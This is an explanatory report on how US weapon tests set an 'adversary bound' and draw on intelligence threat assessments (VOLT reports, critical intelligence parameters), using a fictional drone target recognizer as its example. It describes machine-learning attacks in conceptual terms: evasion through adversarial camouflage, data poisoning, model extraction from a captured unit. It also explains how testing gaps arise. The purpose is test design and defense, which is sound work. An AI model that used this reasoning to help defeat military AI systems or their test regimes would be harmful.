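# Intelligence threat assessments and the enemy that weapons are tested against

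## What is an adversary bound, and why does a weapon test need one?

Before a new weapon enters service in the United States, the military tests it against an imitation of the enemy. The imitation may be a captured radar, a computer model of a missile battery, or a team of people with orders to jam and deceive the system. Somebody has to decide how capable to make it, and the adversary bound is the limit they set on what testers assume the enemy knows, can reach, possesses and does. A test result holds only for enemies within that limit. Every weapon test has an adversary bound, whether or not anyone writes it down. The bound is harder to set for a weapon that relies on machine learning, because an enemy can make the weapon fail through small, deliberate changes to its input.

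### How a weapon reaches the field

A weapon program starts with a requirement, a military service's statement of something its forces need to be able to do. The Defense Department (since September 2025 also called the Department of War) then pays a contractor to develop a system that meets it. Engineers test prototypes during development. A major program then goes through an operational test, in which ordinary troops use the weapon under conditions meant to resemble combat, before the department decides on full-rate production. Testing continues after units receive the weapon, because both the weapon and its likely opponents change. Quicker routes for urgent needs, prototypes and software shorten or rearrange these steps.

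The program manager runs the program day to day and answers for its budget, schedule and contracts. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which sets Department of Defense policy for operational testing, also requires the manager to budget for the tests, make sure stand-ins for enemy threats are ready early, and build the test strategy around the future threats projected in intelligence assessments.

The milestone decision authority, an official above the program manager, approves a program's move to its next phase and can therefore hold a weapon back. The officials who fill this role have been changing. In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that new portfolio acquisition executives would replace the existing program executive offices, and that the line of authority would run directly from the program manager to them, according to *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter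 success* (Lopez, 2026). The Air Force gave its portfolio executives milestone decision authority from July 4, 2026, with exceptions for certain programs, according to the acquisition policy notice *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (AFACPO, 2026).

Operational testers work for a government agency separate from the program office. They plan and run the operational test and judge whether the weapon is effective (whether troops can accomplish the mission with it) and suitable (whether troops can keep it working in the field). The contractor's employees may take part only in the roles they would have once the weapon is deployed.

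The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees this work but does not run it. For programs on the Director's oversight list, no operational test may begin until the Director has approved the plan. The Director then sends an independent report to the Secretary of Defense, the milestone decision authority and Congress. A May 2025 memo from Hegseth sharply cut the office, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of oversight. The office had 173 programs on its list in 2025, and some of the remaining staff told GAO, Congress's auditor, that they now cover kinds of weapon in which they have no expertise. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*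 describes the change as returning test oversight to the military services for most programs.

### A component that nobody programmed by hand

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Instead of writing rules, as programmers do for conventional software, developers show the model a large set of examples, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers whenever the output is wrong. Image models can have up to hundreds of millions of these numbers, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). Most of them have no meaning that an engineer could identify by looking at them.

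An armed drone might use a target recognizer, a component that marks mobile air-defense missile launchers in camera images. Its developers collect images, label the ones that contain launchers, and train the recognizer until its answers match the labels. No one writes down what a launcher looks like, so the recognizer relies on whatever patterns happened to separate launchers from everything else in the training images. Some of those patterns may have little to do with launchers.

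The Air Force met a version of this problem in 2021. An experimental recognizer did well in the conditions it was trained for, with images of a single surface-to-air missile seen at a slant. It failed, without any enemy action, when the Air Force tried it on several missiles seen from almost directly above, according to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*. Its answers were right about 25 percent of the time, although its confidence scores implied 90 percent. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes Major General Daniel Simpson blaming the training data.

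### How an enemy can attack it

An enemy can search for such weaknesses. The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts known attacks on machine learning into families, three of which matter most for a recognizer.

Evasion happens once the weapon is in use. The enemy changes what the camera picks up so that the model gives a wrong answer, though a person looking at the same scene would often still identify the launcher easily. Data poisoning happens earlier, when the enemy gets altered examples into the training data, leaving the finished model with a flaw that the enemy can exploit later. In extraction, the enemy learns about the model, such as its structure or its internal numbers. Extraction does not itself cause a missed target, but it can make evasion much easier to prepare.

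The vocabulary is not quite settled. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers of AI-enabled weapons to include evasion, data poisoning and extraction, but its glossary defines extraction as retrieving information from data with the help of AI, which is not an attack. The NIST definition does describe something an enemy would do.

Defenses exist against all three, but there is no general proof that any of them works. Cryptographers can prove that some of their methods are secure under stated conditions, but NIST notes that no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use. Developers adopt a defense because it has held up so far. NIST also notes that evasion researchers have repeatedly published defenses after testing them against fairly weak attackers, only for stronger attackers to break them. The original experiments may have been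 sound, but the attackers in them were too weak.

### What 300 successful trials show

The obvious way to test the recognizer is to try it on many images, but testers can try only a sample of the possible ones. A gray image of just 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number more than 24,000 digits long.

Suppose testers draw 300 scenes at random from the conditions in which they expect the drone to fly, each with a launcher in it, and the recognizer finds the launcher every time. If its true failure rate on such scenes is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^300, which drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.0099. A failure rate above 1 percent would therefore produce at least one failure in more than 95 out of 100 such series, so the testers can state with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher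 than about 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same limit. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications, as a reminder that observing no complications does not mean there is no risk.

A surgeon can mostly rely on such a limit, because bile ducts don't change in response to the operation. The 1 percent limit applies only to scenes drawn the same way as the 300, and an enemy doesn't choose scenes at random.

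Suppose the recognizer fails whenever a certain combination of netting and shadow covers the launcher, and this combination occurs by chance in one of every thousand ordinary scenes. The true failure rate is then 0.1 percent, well under the limit. The chance that 300 random trials all miss the flaw is 0.999^300, or about 74 percent. If the enemy then discovers the combination and puts it over every launcher, the failure rate in combat rises to nearly 100 percent, even though the recognizer hasn't changed and the statistics were correct.

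With 3,000 successes the limit falls to 0.1 percent, but it still applies only to the average failure rate over ordinary scenes. The defender needs to know the failure rate in the worst scene the enemy can arrange. Some of those scenes may never occur unless somebody builds them on purpose, so random sampling from ordinary conditions may never include them, however many trials are run.

Testers include enemy tricks in their trials, so they have to decide which tricks to allow, who prepares them, with what information and over how many weeks. They have to set some limit on the enemy, because one who could rewrite the recognizer's internal numbers at will would defeat any recognizer, and a test against that enemy would give the same result for a good weapon as for a bad one.

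### The five elements of a bound

NIST classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goal, by the attacker's capabilities and access, and by how much the attacker knows about the system. These carry over directly to a weapon test. Two practical limits, resources and time, belong beside them, because a trick that is possible in principle may still be beyond a particular army in a particular month. A complete bound for the recognizer might look like this (the details are invented):

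| Element | Limit on the enemy |
|---|---|
| Goal | To keep its launchers from being recognized. The enemy is not trying to make the drone strike something else. |
| Knowledge | Knows that the drone uses a camera and a trained recognizer. Does not know the model's design, internal numbers or training images. |
| Access | Can change the look of its own launchers and their surroundings. Cannot alter the training data or the drone's software, and has no working recognizer to practice on. |
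| Resources | Ten engineers, commercial computers, and materials that a field unit can carry. |
| Time | Thirty days of preparation before the first attack. |

To test against this bound, the operational testers give a red team (people who play the enemy) the same information, equipment and 30 days, and the red team picks the best disguise it can find. The testers then run 300 fresh trials with that disguise, in varied weather and terrain. If the recognizer again finds every launcher, they can claim with 95 percent confidence that it misses no more than about 1 percent of launchers under the best disguise that a red team within these limits found in 30 days. This claim is of military interest because it concerns an opponent who was trying to win, but it is weaker than a claim about every enemy within the bound, since a more gifted red team might have found a better disguise.

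Suppose a drone comes down nearly intact behind enemy lines, and the enemy's engineers get its recognizer running on a bench. This relaxes only one element of the bound, which is access. The goal, the ten engineers and the 30 days stay the same, and at the start the engineers know no more about the model than before. But they can now test each disguise on the real recognizer before using it, and they may be able to extract enough about the model to search for disguises more efficiently.

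The 300 successes are still valid, but they no longer support the claim that commanders care about. The testers can either add a condition to the claim ("as long as the enemy has no working unit") or give the red team a recognizer and repeat the test. Suppose they repeat it, and the recognizer now misses 120 of 300 launchers. The weapon then has two correct test results, a miss rate of at most 1 percent and one of around 40 percent. Neither figure means much to a reader who doesn't know which adversary bound it goes with.

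Every enemy within the narrow bound is also within the wide one, because an enemy with a captured recognizer can choose not to use it. A good result under the wide bound would therefore carry over to the narrow one, but a good result under the narrow bound does not carry over to a wider one. Researchers use this when they study white-box attacks, in which they grant the attacker full knowledge of the model. NIST acknowledges that few real attackers know that much, but the exercise tests a defense against something close to the worst case.

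### Why the bound usually comes from intelligence

Most of the entries in the table are claims about a foreign military: how many engineers it can spare for the problem, what equipment it has, whether it has recovered a crashed drone, and how quickly its units pass on a trick that worked. Testers can't measure any of this on a test range, and the contractor knows the recognizer better than anyone but has no special knowledge of the enemy. Intelligence agencies have the job of collecting such facts, usually against the other country's wishes.

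The Department of Defense instruction requires those who plan and run operational tests to use the intelligence agencies' latest knowledge, and it places an intelligence representative on the team that draws up each program's test strategy. For major programs, the main document is the Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) report, an intelligence assessment written for each program. The instruction also covers threats expected at any time in the program's life, which can last decades. Analysts have to forecast the threats for much of that period because there is nothing yet to observe.

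Two of the five elements, what the enemy knows about the recognizer and whether the enemy can get access to it, depend partly on the American side. They are affected by how well the contractor guards its networks, whether any training images came from public sources, and how often drones crash intact. An analyst who studies foreign armies may have no information on any of these, while the program office has, or should have, a good deal. A bound based only on foreign intelligence can therefore be accurate about the skill of the enemy's engineers but wrong about what information and hardware they already have.

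## Who writes the threat assessment, and what does validation certify?

Analysts at the intelligence production centers, military bodies that each study one class of foreign weapons, write standard chapters for VOLT reports, called threat modules. An analyst who works with the weapon program helps choose the relevant modules and explains what they mean for that weapon. Then either the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's central agency for military intelligence, or the service buying the weapon validates the report. Validation certifies that the report is complete, uses accepted methods and agrees with existing intelligence positions, but not that its forecast will come true.

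### The report it replaced

The VOLT report replaced the System Threat Assessment Report, which analysts wrote separately for each major program. In November 2013 the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Acquisitions sent DIA's director a memorandum asking for more timely and relevant assessments. According to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2019), program officials had complained that the process was slow and its timing erratic, so they sometimes received assessments without the latest information. The intelligence side also complained that its analysts spent a great deal of effort writing the same things twice.

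Officials interviewed for GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2016) were blunter about the old reports, which took as long as nine months to produce and often ran to several hundred pages. The reports tended to reach the program office after the requirements had been approved and well after design work had begun. Program managers used them mainly to meet the document requirements for the next milestone meeting. Air Force officials working on a replacement for the JSTARS radar surveillance aircraft found theirs too long, too fragmented and too general to use. DIA had found that as much as 80 percent of the material in the old reports was repetitive and not specific to any program.

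If a late report shows that the enemy will be stronger than the designers assumed, the program manager learns this when the design is already expensive to change, and so has good reason to hope that the report is wrong.

DIA began developing the VOLT report in fiscal year 2015 and tested it on programs including the JSTARS replacement. Its analysts wrote the report for the JSTARS replacement in three months. DIA added the new system to its own policy in September 2016, and the Defense Department did the same in August 2017.

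Some intended users had doubts. Army officials told GAO in 2016 that a report built from ready-made modules might contain less detail about their systems than the old one did. Some Navy officials expected another long document full of material irrelevant to their programs. Officials on the JSTARS replacement said that DIA was introducing a tool to relieve its own overstretched analysts and had not consulted the program offices. Part of this was a misunderstanding, since Army and Navy officials did not know that DIA meant to keep updating the modules, and DIA admitted that it had explained the idea badly. The Army's worry about detail is harder to dismiss, because analysts who write one chapter for dozens of programs cannot examine any one program's weak points in depth.

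The change also took longer than planned. In 2019 the production centers were still working out how to standardize the modules and coordinate with one another, and the Missile Defense Agency, for one, was waiting for modules it needed for its VOLT report.

### From 300 modules to one report

The library that GAO described in 2019 was to hold 300 modules on topics such as electronic warfare, air-to-air missiles and enemy tactics, each projecting technologies and trends 20 years ahead. The most recent public account of how a service handles these modules is the U.S. Space Force's *Space Force Guidance Memorandum to SPFI 14-411 Space Force Acquisition Intelligence* (2026), which combines a February instruction with an April amendment. The National Space Intelligence Center writes the modules on foreign space weapons, and DIA tasks it with updating them at least every two years. Once validated,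 a module is the official position of the department's intelligence organizations on its topic.

Work on a VOLT report for one program begins when the program's acquisition intelligence analyst files a request through an online system that DIA runs. (Acquisition intelligence is the Department of Defense's name for intelligence work on behalf of weapon programs.) The next step is to form a threat steering group, whose members come from the program office, the test organizations, and DIA or the service's production center, according to the department's *Intelligence Support to the Adaptive Acquisition Framework (ISTAAF) Guidebook* (2021). The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation also sends a representative if the program is on the Director's oversight list.

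The group reviews the weapon's critical components and its key performance parameters (the few performance figures that the service considers essential) and decides which threats are relevant to them. For the armed drone with a trained target recognizer, it might select modules on mobile air defenses, on camouflage and decoys, and on electronic warfare. It would also have to decide whether to include attacks on machine learning. A group of air-defense specialists could easily leave them out, and everyone who later relied on the report would then use an adversary bound in which the enemy never tries to fool the recognizer.

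The analysts then assemble the report. It covers the enemy's strategy and tactics, the present and projected size of its forces, the performance of its weapons, and the technology it is likely to develop or buy. The amount of new writing seems to vary. DIA told GAO that a VOLT report need only list the relevant modules, with extra information where necessary. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a fuller document, in which the analysts explain why each module matters to the program. For a component as unusual as the recognizer, that explanation would provide most of the report's value.

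Who validates the report depends on the program's category. The guidebook has DIA validate the reports for category ID programs and for their counterparts among large information systems. The service validates the rest. Categories ID and IC both cover major programs, which in 2016 meant those on which the department expected to spend more than $480 million for research, development and testing, or more than $2.79 billion for procurement, in 2014 dollars. The milestone decision authority is the Pentagon's acquisition chief for category ID programs and an official in the service or agency that runs the program for category IC.

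Major programs on the standard acquisition route and any program on the Director's oversight list each need their own VOLT report. Smaller programs with similar weapons can share one. Programs on the faster routes can request a report but receive one only if the intelligence organizations have the capacity. Otherwise the program's analyst may put together an unvalidated assessment from finished intelligence, raw reporting and open sources. The guidebook recommends this because it is often better than having no threat intelligence. That is sensible advice, but it means some of the newest and fastest programs may be working from a threat assessment that nobody outside the program has checked.

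A program can also seek a waiver. Under the 2017 policy, the milestone decision authority could waive the VOLT report, but the Director also had to agree if the program was on the oversight list. The Department of the Air Force's *Acquisition Intelligence* (2025) requires a program that seeks a waiver from this kind of document to record it in its acquisition strategy, where later readers can find it. The weakness of letting the milestone decision authority grant waivers is that the same authority answers for the program's cost and schedule, and a demanding threat assessment can hurt both.

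All of this depends on a fairly small number of people. According to GAO, the services had 386 positions for intelligence support to weapon programs in July 2016, including 243 in the Air Force and 11 in the Marine Corps. The Air Force required special training for the job, the Army offered it but did not require it, and the Navy had no service-wide formal training. GAO concluded that the department could not be sure these people were prepared for the work.

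### What the four checks cover

DIA's validators examine four things, as GAO lists them. They check whether

1. the intelligence in the report is complete and suits its purpose;
2. the report agrees with the evidence, with the positions that the intelligence agencies have already taken, and with their standards for analysis;
3. the analysts reached their judgments by accepted methods ("tradecraft," in the profession's own word);
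4. the report follows the directives that apply to it.

In each case the validators compare the report with the intelligence on file, the positions already taken, and the methods and rules in force when they sign it, so they can't confirm that it describes the enemy of 2038 correctly.

Suppose that in 2026 analysts forecast, for the target recognizer, that over the next ten years launcher crews will hide behind netting, smoke and decoys, and are unlikely to use patterns that a computer has designed to defeat image recognition. The analysts have used every relevant photograph and intercepted message, weighed the alternatives in the approved way, and cited their sources correctly. Their forecast matches the module on camouflage, and DIA validates the report. In 2029 a laboratory in the enemy's country starts work on exactly such patterns, and by 2031 the launchers' covers carry them. No one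 did anything wrong in 2026, because the evidence that would have changed the forecast did not exist yet. A validated report is "complete" only relative to what the agencies have managed to collect.

Even a very good set of forecasts will include some that turn out to be wrong. If a report depends on ten independent judgments, each with a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. Real judgments about one enemy are rarely independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but a program that depends on every line of its VOLT report being right needs more than honest analysts can deliver.

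The check for consistency can work against a correct forecast. An analyst who predicted the printed patterns in 2026 would have contradicted the module, and the steering group would have had to bring the two into line. In the Space Force, the deputy chief for intelligence settles disputes over how to interpret the intelligence used in space programs. A single position is still useful, because without one, two programs could prepare for different versions of the same army, and a program manager could look for the analyst with the mildest view of the enemy.

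The drawback of the library is that an error in one module goes into every VOLT report that draws on it. The old reports may have had the same problem, since much of their text was repeated, but correcting them meant finding and revising each one. Now, if somebody notices the mistake, an analyst can correct the module once and every program receives the correction at the same time, which GAO counts among the benefits of the new system.

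The consistency check may also catch less than it used to. A report assembled from validated modules will nearly always agree with existing positions, because the modules already contain them. Reviewers are left to check mostly the selection of modules and the text written specially for the program.

The Department of the Air Force instruction requires the department's analysts to make sure that a program office can trace how the assessment was derived, and calls this critically important for threats that do not exist yet. This requirement has little to do with validation, but it may protect the office better. The same validation covers a paragraph that rests on photographs of a fielded missile and one that rests on an extrapolation, but an engineer who can see the difference can leave more margin for the second.

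### How the assessment stays current

Between updates, the department relies mainly on critical intelligence parameters, which are thresholds of enemy capability that, if reached, may defeat or seriously degrade a particular American system. The Department of the Air Force instruction gives radar cross-section, armor thickness and acoustic characteristics as examples of what a parameter might measure. For an antitank missile, the parameter could be armor thicker than its warhead can pierce. Writers are also supposed to consider how many of the foreign weapons exist and how the enemy is likely to use them, since a single prototype tank with thick armor poses little threat.

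The command that needs the weapon drafts the parameters with the help of intelligence analysts, soon after it has settled the key performance parameters. The production center responsible for that kind of threat approves the wording and then watches for a breach, which occurs when a foreign country reaches the threshold. In the Air Force and Space Force, the centers are supposed to monitor the parameters continuously, review them all periodically, warn programs when a breach seems likely, and notify them when one has happened. But the 2025 instruction makes continuous monitoring "resource dependent" and calls for advance warnings only "as able."

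The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Intelligence* (2020), better known as DoD Instruction 5000.86, sets out what happens after a breach. The program manager convenes the Configuration Steering Board, a panel that reviews changes to a program's requirements and design, to decide how to limit the damage. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff also reviews breaches as required and recommends a response to the organization that set the requirement. In the Space Force, a breach reopens the certification that the program has adequate intelligence behind it. The instruction does not require production to stop or any test result to be withdrawn after a breach. A weapon can therefore remain in service with a good test report after the enemy has passed the threshold that was supposed to matter most. Keeping it in service might be the right decision if no better weapon is available, but commanders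 would need to know about the breach.

The services are meant to see the threat growing and pay for an upgrade before the enemy reaches the threshold, so that no breach occurs. Under the instruction, acquisition strategies, requirements and test plans must therefore focus on the threat projected for at least ten years after initial operational capability, the date when a first unit can use the new system.

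### Twelve years of development and a two-year cycle

Suppose the drone program starts in 2026 and takes 12 years to reach initial operational capability, which is realistic for a major program. The ten-year rule then requires its planners to consider the enemy of 2048. Suppose also that the production centers update their modules every two years, and that engineers somewhere find a useful new way to attack image recognizers every six months. The six-month figure is an assumption for the arithmetic.

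| Year | Program | Latest threat modules | New attack methods since 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Development begins | Project to 2046 | 0 |
| 2028 | Early prototypes | Project to 2048 | 4 |
| 2032 | Main design settled | Project to 2052 | 12 |
| 2037 | Operational test | 2036 edition, projects to 2056 | 22 |
| 2038 | Initial operational capability | Project to 2058 | 24 |
| 2048 | End of the minimum planning period | Project to 2068 | 44 |

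In the first row, the module written in 2026 projects 20 years ahead, to 2046, but the planners need a forecast for 2048. Any program that needs more than ten years to reach the field starts with a similar gap. It is not serious here, because the 2028 update closes it and few people would put much weight on the last two years of a 20-year forecast.

The right-hand column is more troubling because half of the methods that will exist at initial operational capability have yet to be invented when the designers settle on a recognizer in 2032. Analysts face the same problem with missiles in principle, but a new missile takes years to develop and physics limits its performance, so someone who knows an army's missiles today can say a good deal about its missiles in 2038.

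Shorter gaps also cause trouble. A module updated every two years is, on average over that cycle, one year old and so two methods behind. Just before an update, it is four behind. The invented enemy of the previous section needed 30 days to prepare a disguise, so it could prepare about 24, one after another, between two editions of the module. When the Missile Defense Agency asked for yearly updates, two production centers told GAO that this was unrealistic with the staff they had. Yearly updates would halve the average delay but do little for a designer who has to commit in 2032.

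If useful new methods appeared only once every two years, the module cycle would roughly keep up with them, and the table would be much less alarming. Defenders can also retrain the recognizer far faster than they can redesign an airframe. Much of what goes into an adversary bound, including the number of launchers an army owns and how it trains their crews, changes slowly whatever happens in machine learning, and the two-year cycle suits it reasonably well.

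### A parameter for the target recognizer

A production center can report a breach of a critical intelligence parameter before the next module comes out, so a good parameter could make up for some of the delay. Writing one for the recognizer is worth trying, with an easier case first for comparison.

Suppose the crews who control the drone work from a base 1,200 kilometers from enemy territory. The program could adopt as a parameter that the enemy has at least 50 conventional ballistic missiles with a range of more than 1,200 kilometers. Analysts can monitor this because missiles have to be tested in the open, where radars and satellites can follow them. A public intelligence assessment that GAO drew on counted about 70 foreign ballistic missile flight tests in 2005 and nearly 180 in 2016. Range is a single number that doesn't depend on changes the Americans make to their drone, and a missile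 that can fly 1,500 kilometers can also reach a target at 1,200.

For the recognizer, suppose the key performance parameter is that it must find at least 90 percent of mobile launchers. "The enemy can fool AI" would be useless as a threshold, since every image recognizer can be fooled under some conditions. A more serious attempt might be:

*At least one enemy battalion can disguise its launchers, with materials that it carries into the field, so that version 4 of the recognizer misses more than 10 percent of them in daylight at distances of 2 to 5 kilometers.*

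This has a number, a set of conditions and a minimum quantity, much as the Air Force asks. It is measurable in principle, but an analyst will have trouble finding out whether the enemy has reached it.

The analyst may have only a satellite photograph of a launcher under odd-looking netting, which isn't enough to determine the recognizer's miss rate. Somebody has to reproduce the netting, put it on a launcher, and run version 4 against it in varied scenes. If the recognizer misses 5 launchers in 50 trials, the observed rate is 10 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3 to 22 percent. With 30 misses in 300 trials, it runs from about 7 to 14 percent. The analyst also has to estimate a missile's range, but can do so without borrowing a classified component from the program office.

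The threshold also moves. If the developers retrain the recognizer and release version 5, the same netting may stop working or work better than before. The parameter could therefore go from breached to not breached, or the reverse, without the enemy doing anything, and the program would have to repeat the trials after every release. One disguise also doesn't imply another the way a range of 1,500 kilometers implies one of 1,200, so an enemy who can reliably defeat version 4 might have no idea how to defeat version 5.

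The enemy can do most of its search for a better pattern indoors, with computers, cameras and perhaps a captured recognizer. None of this produces an event as visible as a missile launch. The U.S. Space Force instruction tells its center to warn programs of coming breaches caused by a foreign country's "demonstrated threat capability." An enemy usually demonstrates a missile on a test range, but it could first demonstrate a good disguise in battle, when the drones fly over the launchers and report nothing.

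An American red team might well find such a disguise earlier. The discovery would be valuable, but it would not count as a breach under this wording, because the parameter concerns what a foreign army can do. The program would need another rule requiring it to act on what its own testers find.

The program can get around part of the difficulty by choosing events that someone can observe. It could adopt as a parameter that the enemy has held an intact drone for more than 30 days, or that enemy launcher crews regularly practice hiding from drones that carry recognizers of their own. The first has the advantage that the American side knows how many drones it has lost and, in many cases, where they came down. Neither event would prove that the recognizer will fail, and it could fail without either, but each would be a signal to run the disguise trials again. That is probably the most a parameter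 can do for a component of this kind, whereas for the missile a parameter comes close to measuring the danger itself.

### What stands in late 2026

On August 20, 2025, Hegseth signed a memorandum to reform the joint requirements process. The memorandum ended the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the two-decade-old procedure through which the Joint Staff reviewed what the services wanted to buy. Bertuca (2026), in *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process*, reported that the replacement gives the services more authority and ties requirements more closely to funding. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* dates the changeover to January 15, 2026. Some older programs still use the old procedure.

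Acquisition policy then changed in November 2025. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) lists four documents connected with a November 7 speech, including a new acquisition strategy and a directive that turns the Defense Acquisition System into the "Warfighting Acquisition System." Under the strategy, the Department of War wants its new portfolio acquisition executives to be able to move money and adjust a system's features quickly. That might help after a breach, because one official could both order and fund the upgrade.

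The main rules on threat assessments seem to have survived, including the requirements to plan for the threat ten years after initial operational capability and to convene the steering board after a breach. The university's log lists no new edition of DoD Instruction 5000.86 since September 2020, though the log covers only major updates and its latest entry dates from April 8, 2026. The Space Force still cited the 2020 instruction as current in February 2026.

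The Space Force instruction relies on DIA Instruction 5000.002 for its rules on modules and critical intelligence parameters. Its list of references also includes a defense intelligence standard from April 2024, number 401, titled *Defense Intelligence Threat Support to Acquisition*. Judging by its title, the standard seems to cover the same subject and may replace the older instruction, but the Space Force doesn't explain how the two are related.

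Some of the references are out of date. The February instruction requires the National Space Intelligence Center to monitor parameters according to the manual of the old joint requirements process, which the Pentagon had replaced a month earlier. DoD Instruction 5000.86 also bases the Joint Chiefs' review of breaches on the old rules. The Space Force corrected part of this in its April 16 amendment, which refers to current Joint Staff guidance. The amendment also uses "Capability Intelligence Parameters" where the February text has "Critical Intelligence Parameters," with the same abbreviation. The change could be a new official name or a mistake.

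The amendment changes certification more substantially. Every Space Force requirement now needs one intelligence certification when it is entered into the system and another before officials certify the acquisition strategy, whichever acquisition route the program takes. Sponsors should also name emerging technologies that would seriously degrade the planned system if an enemy fielded them. For a weapon with a target recognizer, counter-AI would be an obvious candidate. Like validation, certification covers the process. It confirms that threat intelligence was used and that the intelligence agencies can support the program. The amendment lapses after a year unless the Space Force writes it into the instruction sooner.

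The other services are also writing their own rules. The U.S. Air Force's *Interim Air Force Guidance for Requirements Process* (2026), dated July 10, cites both the August 2025 memorandum and the new joint manual of January 2026.

The reforms could also change who validates threat assessments, even if the validation rules stay the same. DIA's role depends on a program being in category ID, where the Pentagon's acquisition chief makes the milestone decisions. If the department hands more of those decisions to the services, more programs will fall into the categories where the service validates the report itself. A program that drops off the oversight list no longer has the Director's representative in its threat steering group, and unless it is a major program on the standard route, it may no longer need a VOLT report of its own. In both cases, the service that wants the weapon would have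 more control over the description of the enemy that the weapon has to beat.

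## How does a threat report become a test condition?

A VOLT report is mostly prose, so testers need a threat representation, meaning the equipment, computer model or red team that stands in for the enemy. Somebody has to choose it, pay for it, compare it with the real threat and get it to a test range in time for the test. In the process, the description of the enemy becomes more definite and usually narrower.

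The main document linking the threat report to the tests is the test and evaluation master plan, in which the program manager and the testers agree on what to test, when, and with what money. DoD's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (DoD Manual 5000.100, 2024) requires the plan to describe the threats the weapon will face, justify the choice of threats for the tests, and cite the VOLT report or an equivalent. The plan must also list the threat systems and targets the testers need. If they intend to use surrogates (imitations of the real systems), the plan must state the surrogates' limitations and the cost of accrediting them. The testers then obtain the surrogates, run the tests, and evaluate the results.

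### A jammer comes with units

Suppose the drone receives its orders by radio from a relay aircraft, and the enemy tries to drown them out. The effect depends largely on the jam-to-signal ratio, which is the power that reaches the drone's receiver from the jammer divided by the power that reaches it from the relay. In open air, received power falls with the square of the distance. With similar antennas on both transmitters, the ratio is

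J/S = (P_j / P_s) × (R_s / R_j)²

where P_j and P_s are the powers of the jammer and the relay, and R_j and R_s are their distances from the drone. If the relay transmits 10 watts from 20 kilometers away and the jammer transmits 250 watts from 10 kilometers away, the ratio is 25 × 4, or 100.

Testers who know the jammer's power, frequency and waveform can reproduce its effect without owning one. A 1-watt transmitter about 630 meters from the drone also produces a ratio of 100. A radio link that works at this ratio should also work against a weaker or more distant jammer of the same kind. If analysts later learn that the enemy has doubled the jammer's power, testers can calculate that the ratio rises to 200, which the old test doesn't cover.

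The testing rules rely on such quantities. DoD Manual 5000.99, *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), lists the frequencies, bandwidths, polarization, waveforms and power levels of the transmitters in the area as examples of what a risk assessment should consider. Test plans should give the threshold, such as a jam-to-signal ratio, at which the weapon's protections work. After the test, the testers report the ratio and how long the jamming took to do harm.

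A jammer's effect depends on its waveform as well as its power and frequency. A jammer that imitates the link's own signal may do more harm than one that transmits noise at the same power. One that uses machine learning to change its waveform during an engagement doesn't fit well into a list of waveforms, but its power still limits what it can do from a given distance, so analysts can give testers a firm limit.

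### The recognizer takes the same route

Suppose that by 2034 the analysts have noticed the printed patterns on enemy launchers, and the drone's VOLT report contains the sentence in the first row below. The other rows follow that sentence to the operational test of 2037. (All of it is fictional.)

| Step | How the enemy appears |
|---|---|
| VOLT report | "Some units may have covers with printed patterns that engineers have optimized against image recognition." |
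| Master plan | The enemy uses printed covers. |
| Threat list | Printed covers, four. |
| Threat representation | Four patterns that a contractor designed in six weeks. |
| Accreditation | Four covers that match the enemy's in size, material and color. |
| Test event | 75 trials with each cover, in daylight, on one range. |
| Evaluation | The recognizer missed 6 of 300 launchers under enemy countermeasures. |

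The qualifiers "some units" and "may" are the first details lost, when the team writing the master plan chooses which threats to test against. The team uses a mission-based risk assessment to decide, and DoD's master plan manual requires it to consider threats unique to the weapon's AI components. But the program must either pay for printed covers or not, and its budget does not record how likely the threat is. If the team includes the covers, later readers of the threat list cannot tell that the analysts were unsure about them. If it leaves them out because they are only a possibility, the testers may never consider them again.

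The most information is lost when the threat list is written. The VOLT report describes engineers who optimize patterns, but the list contains four covers. A list of objects works better for a jammer, where the machine is most of the threat. The threat behind the disguise is a group of people who can design a fifth pattern once the first four stop working, and a list of objects can't represent such an adaptive attacker, who changes method after learning how the defense works. The program could budget for a red team instead of covers, but somebody would still have to decide how much the team may know and how long it may work.

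Next, somebody has to make the covers. American agencies go to some trouble to obtain foreign weapons for tests, but a real enemy cover might have little effect on the version of the recognizer being tested. The enemy's engineers optimized its pattern against whatever recognizer they had, perhaps their own or an old American version. The recognizer could then pass without being seriously attacked. A captured jammer doesn't have this problem, because it transmits the same power whichever drone is nearby.

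If no real cover is available, a contractor has to design one. The VOLT report doesn't give the enemy's computing power, the recognizer it practices on, or the number of patterns it tries before choosing one, so the cover reflects the contractor's skill and schedule instead of the enemy's. An engineer with the weapon's own model and six weeks will probably produce a far better disguise than one with free software and an afternoon, but both disguises would satisfy the entry "printed covers, four."

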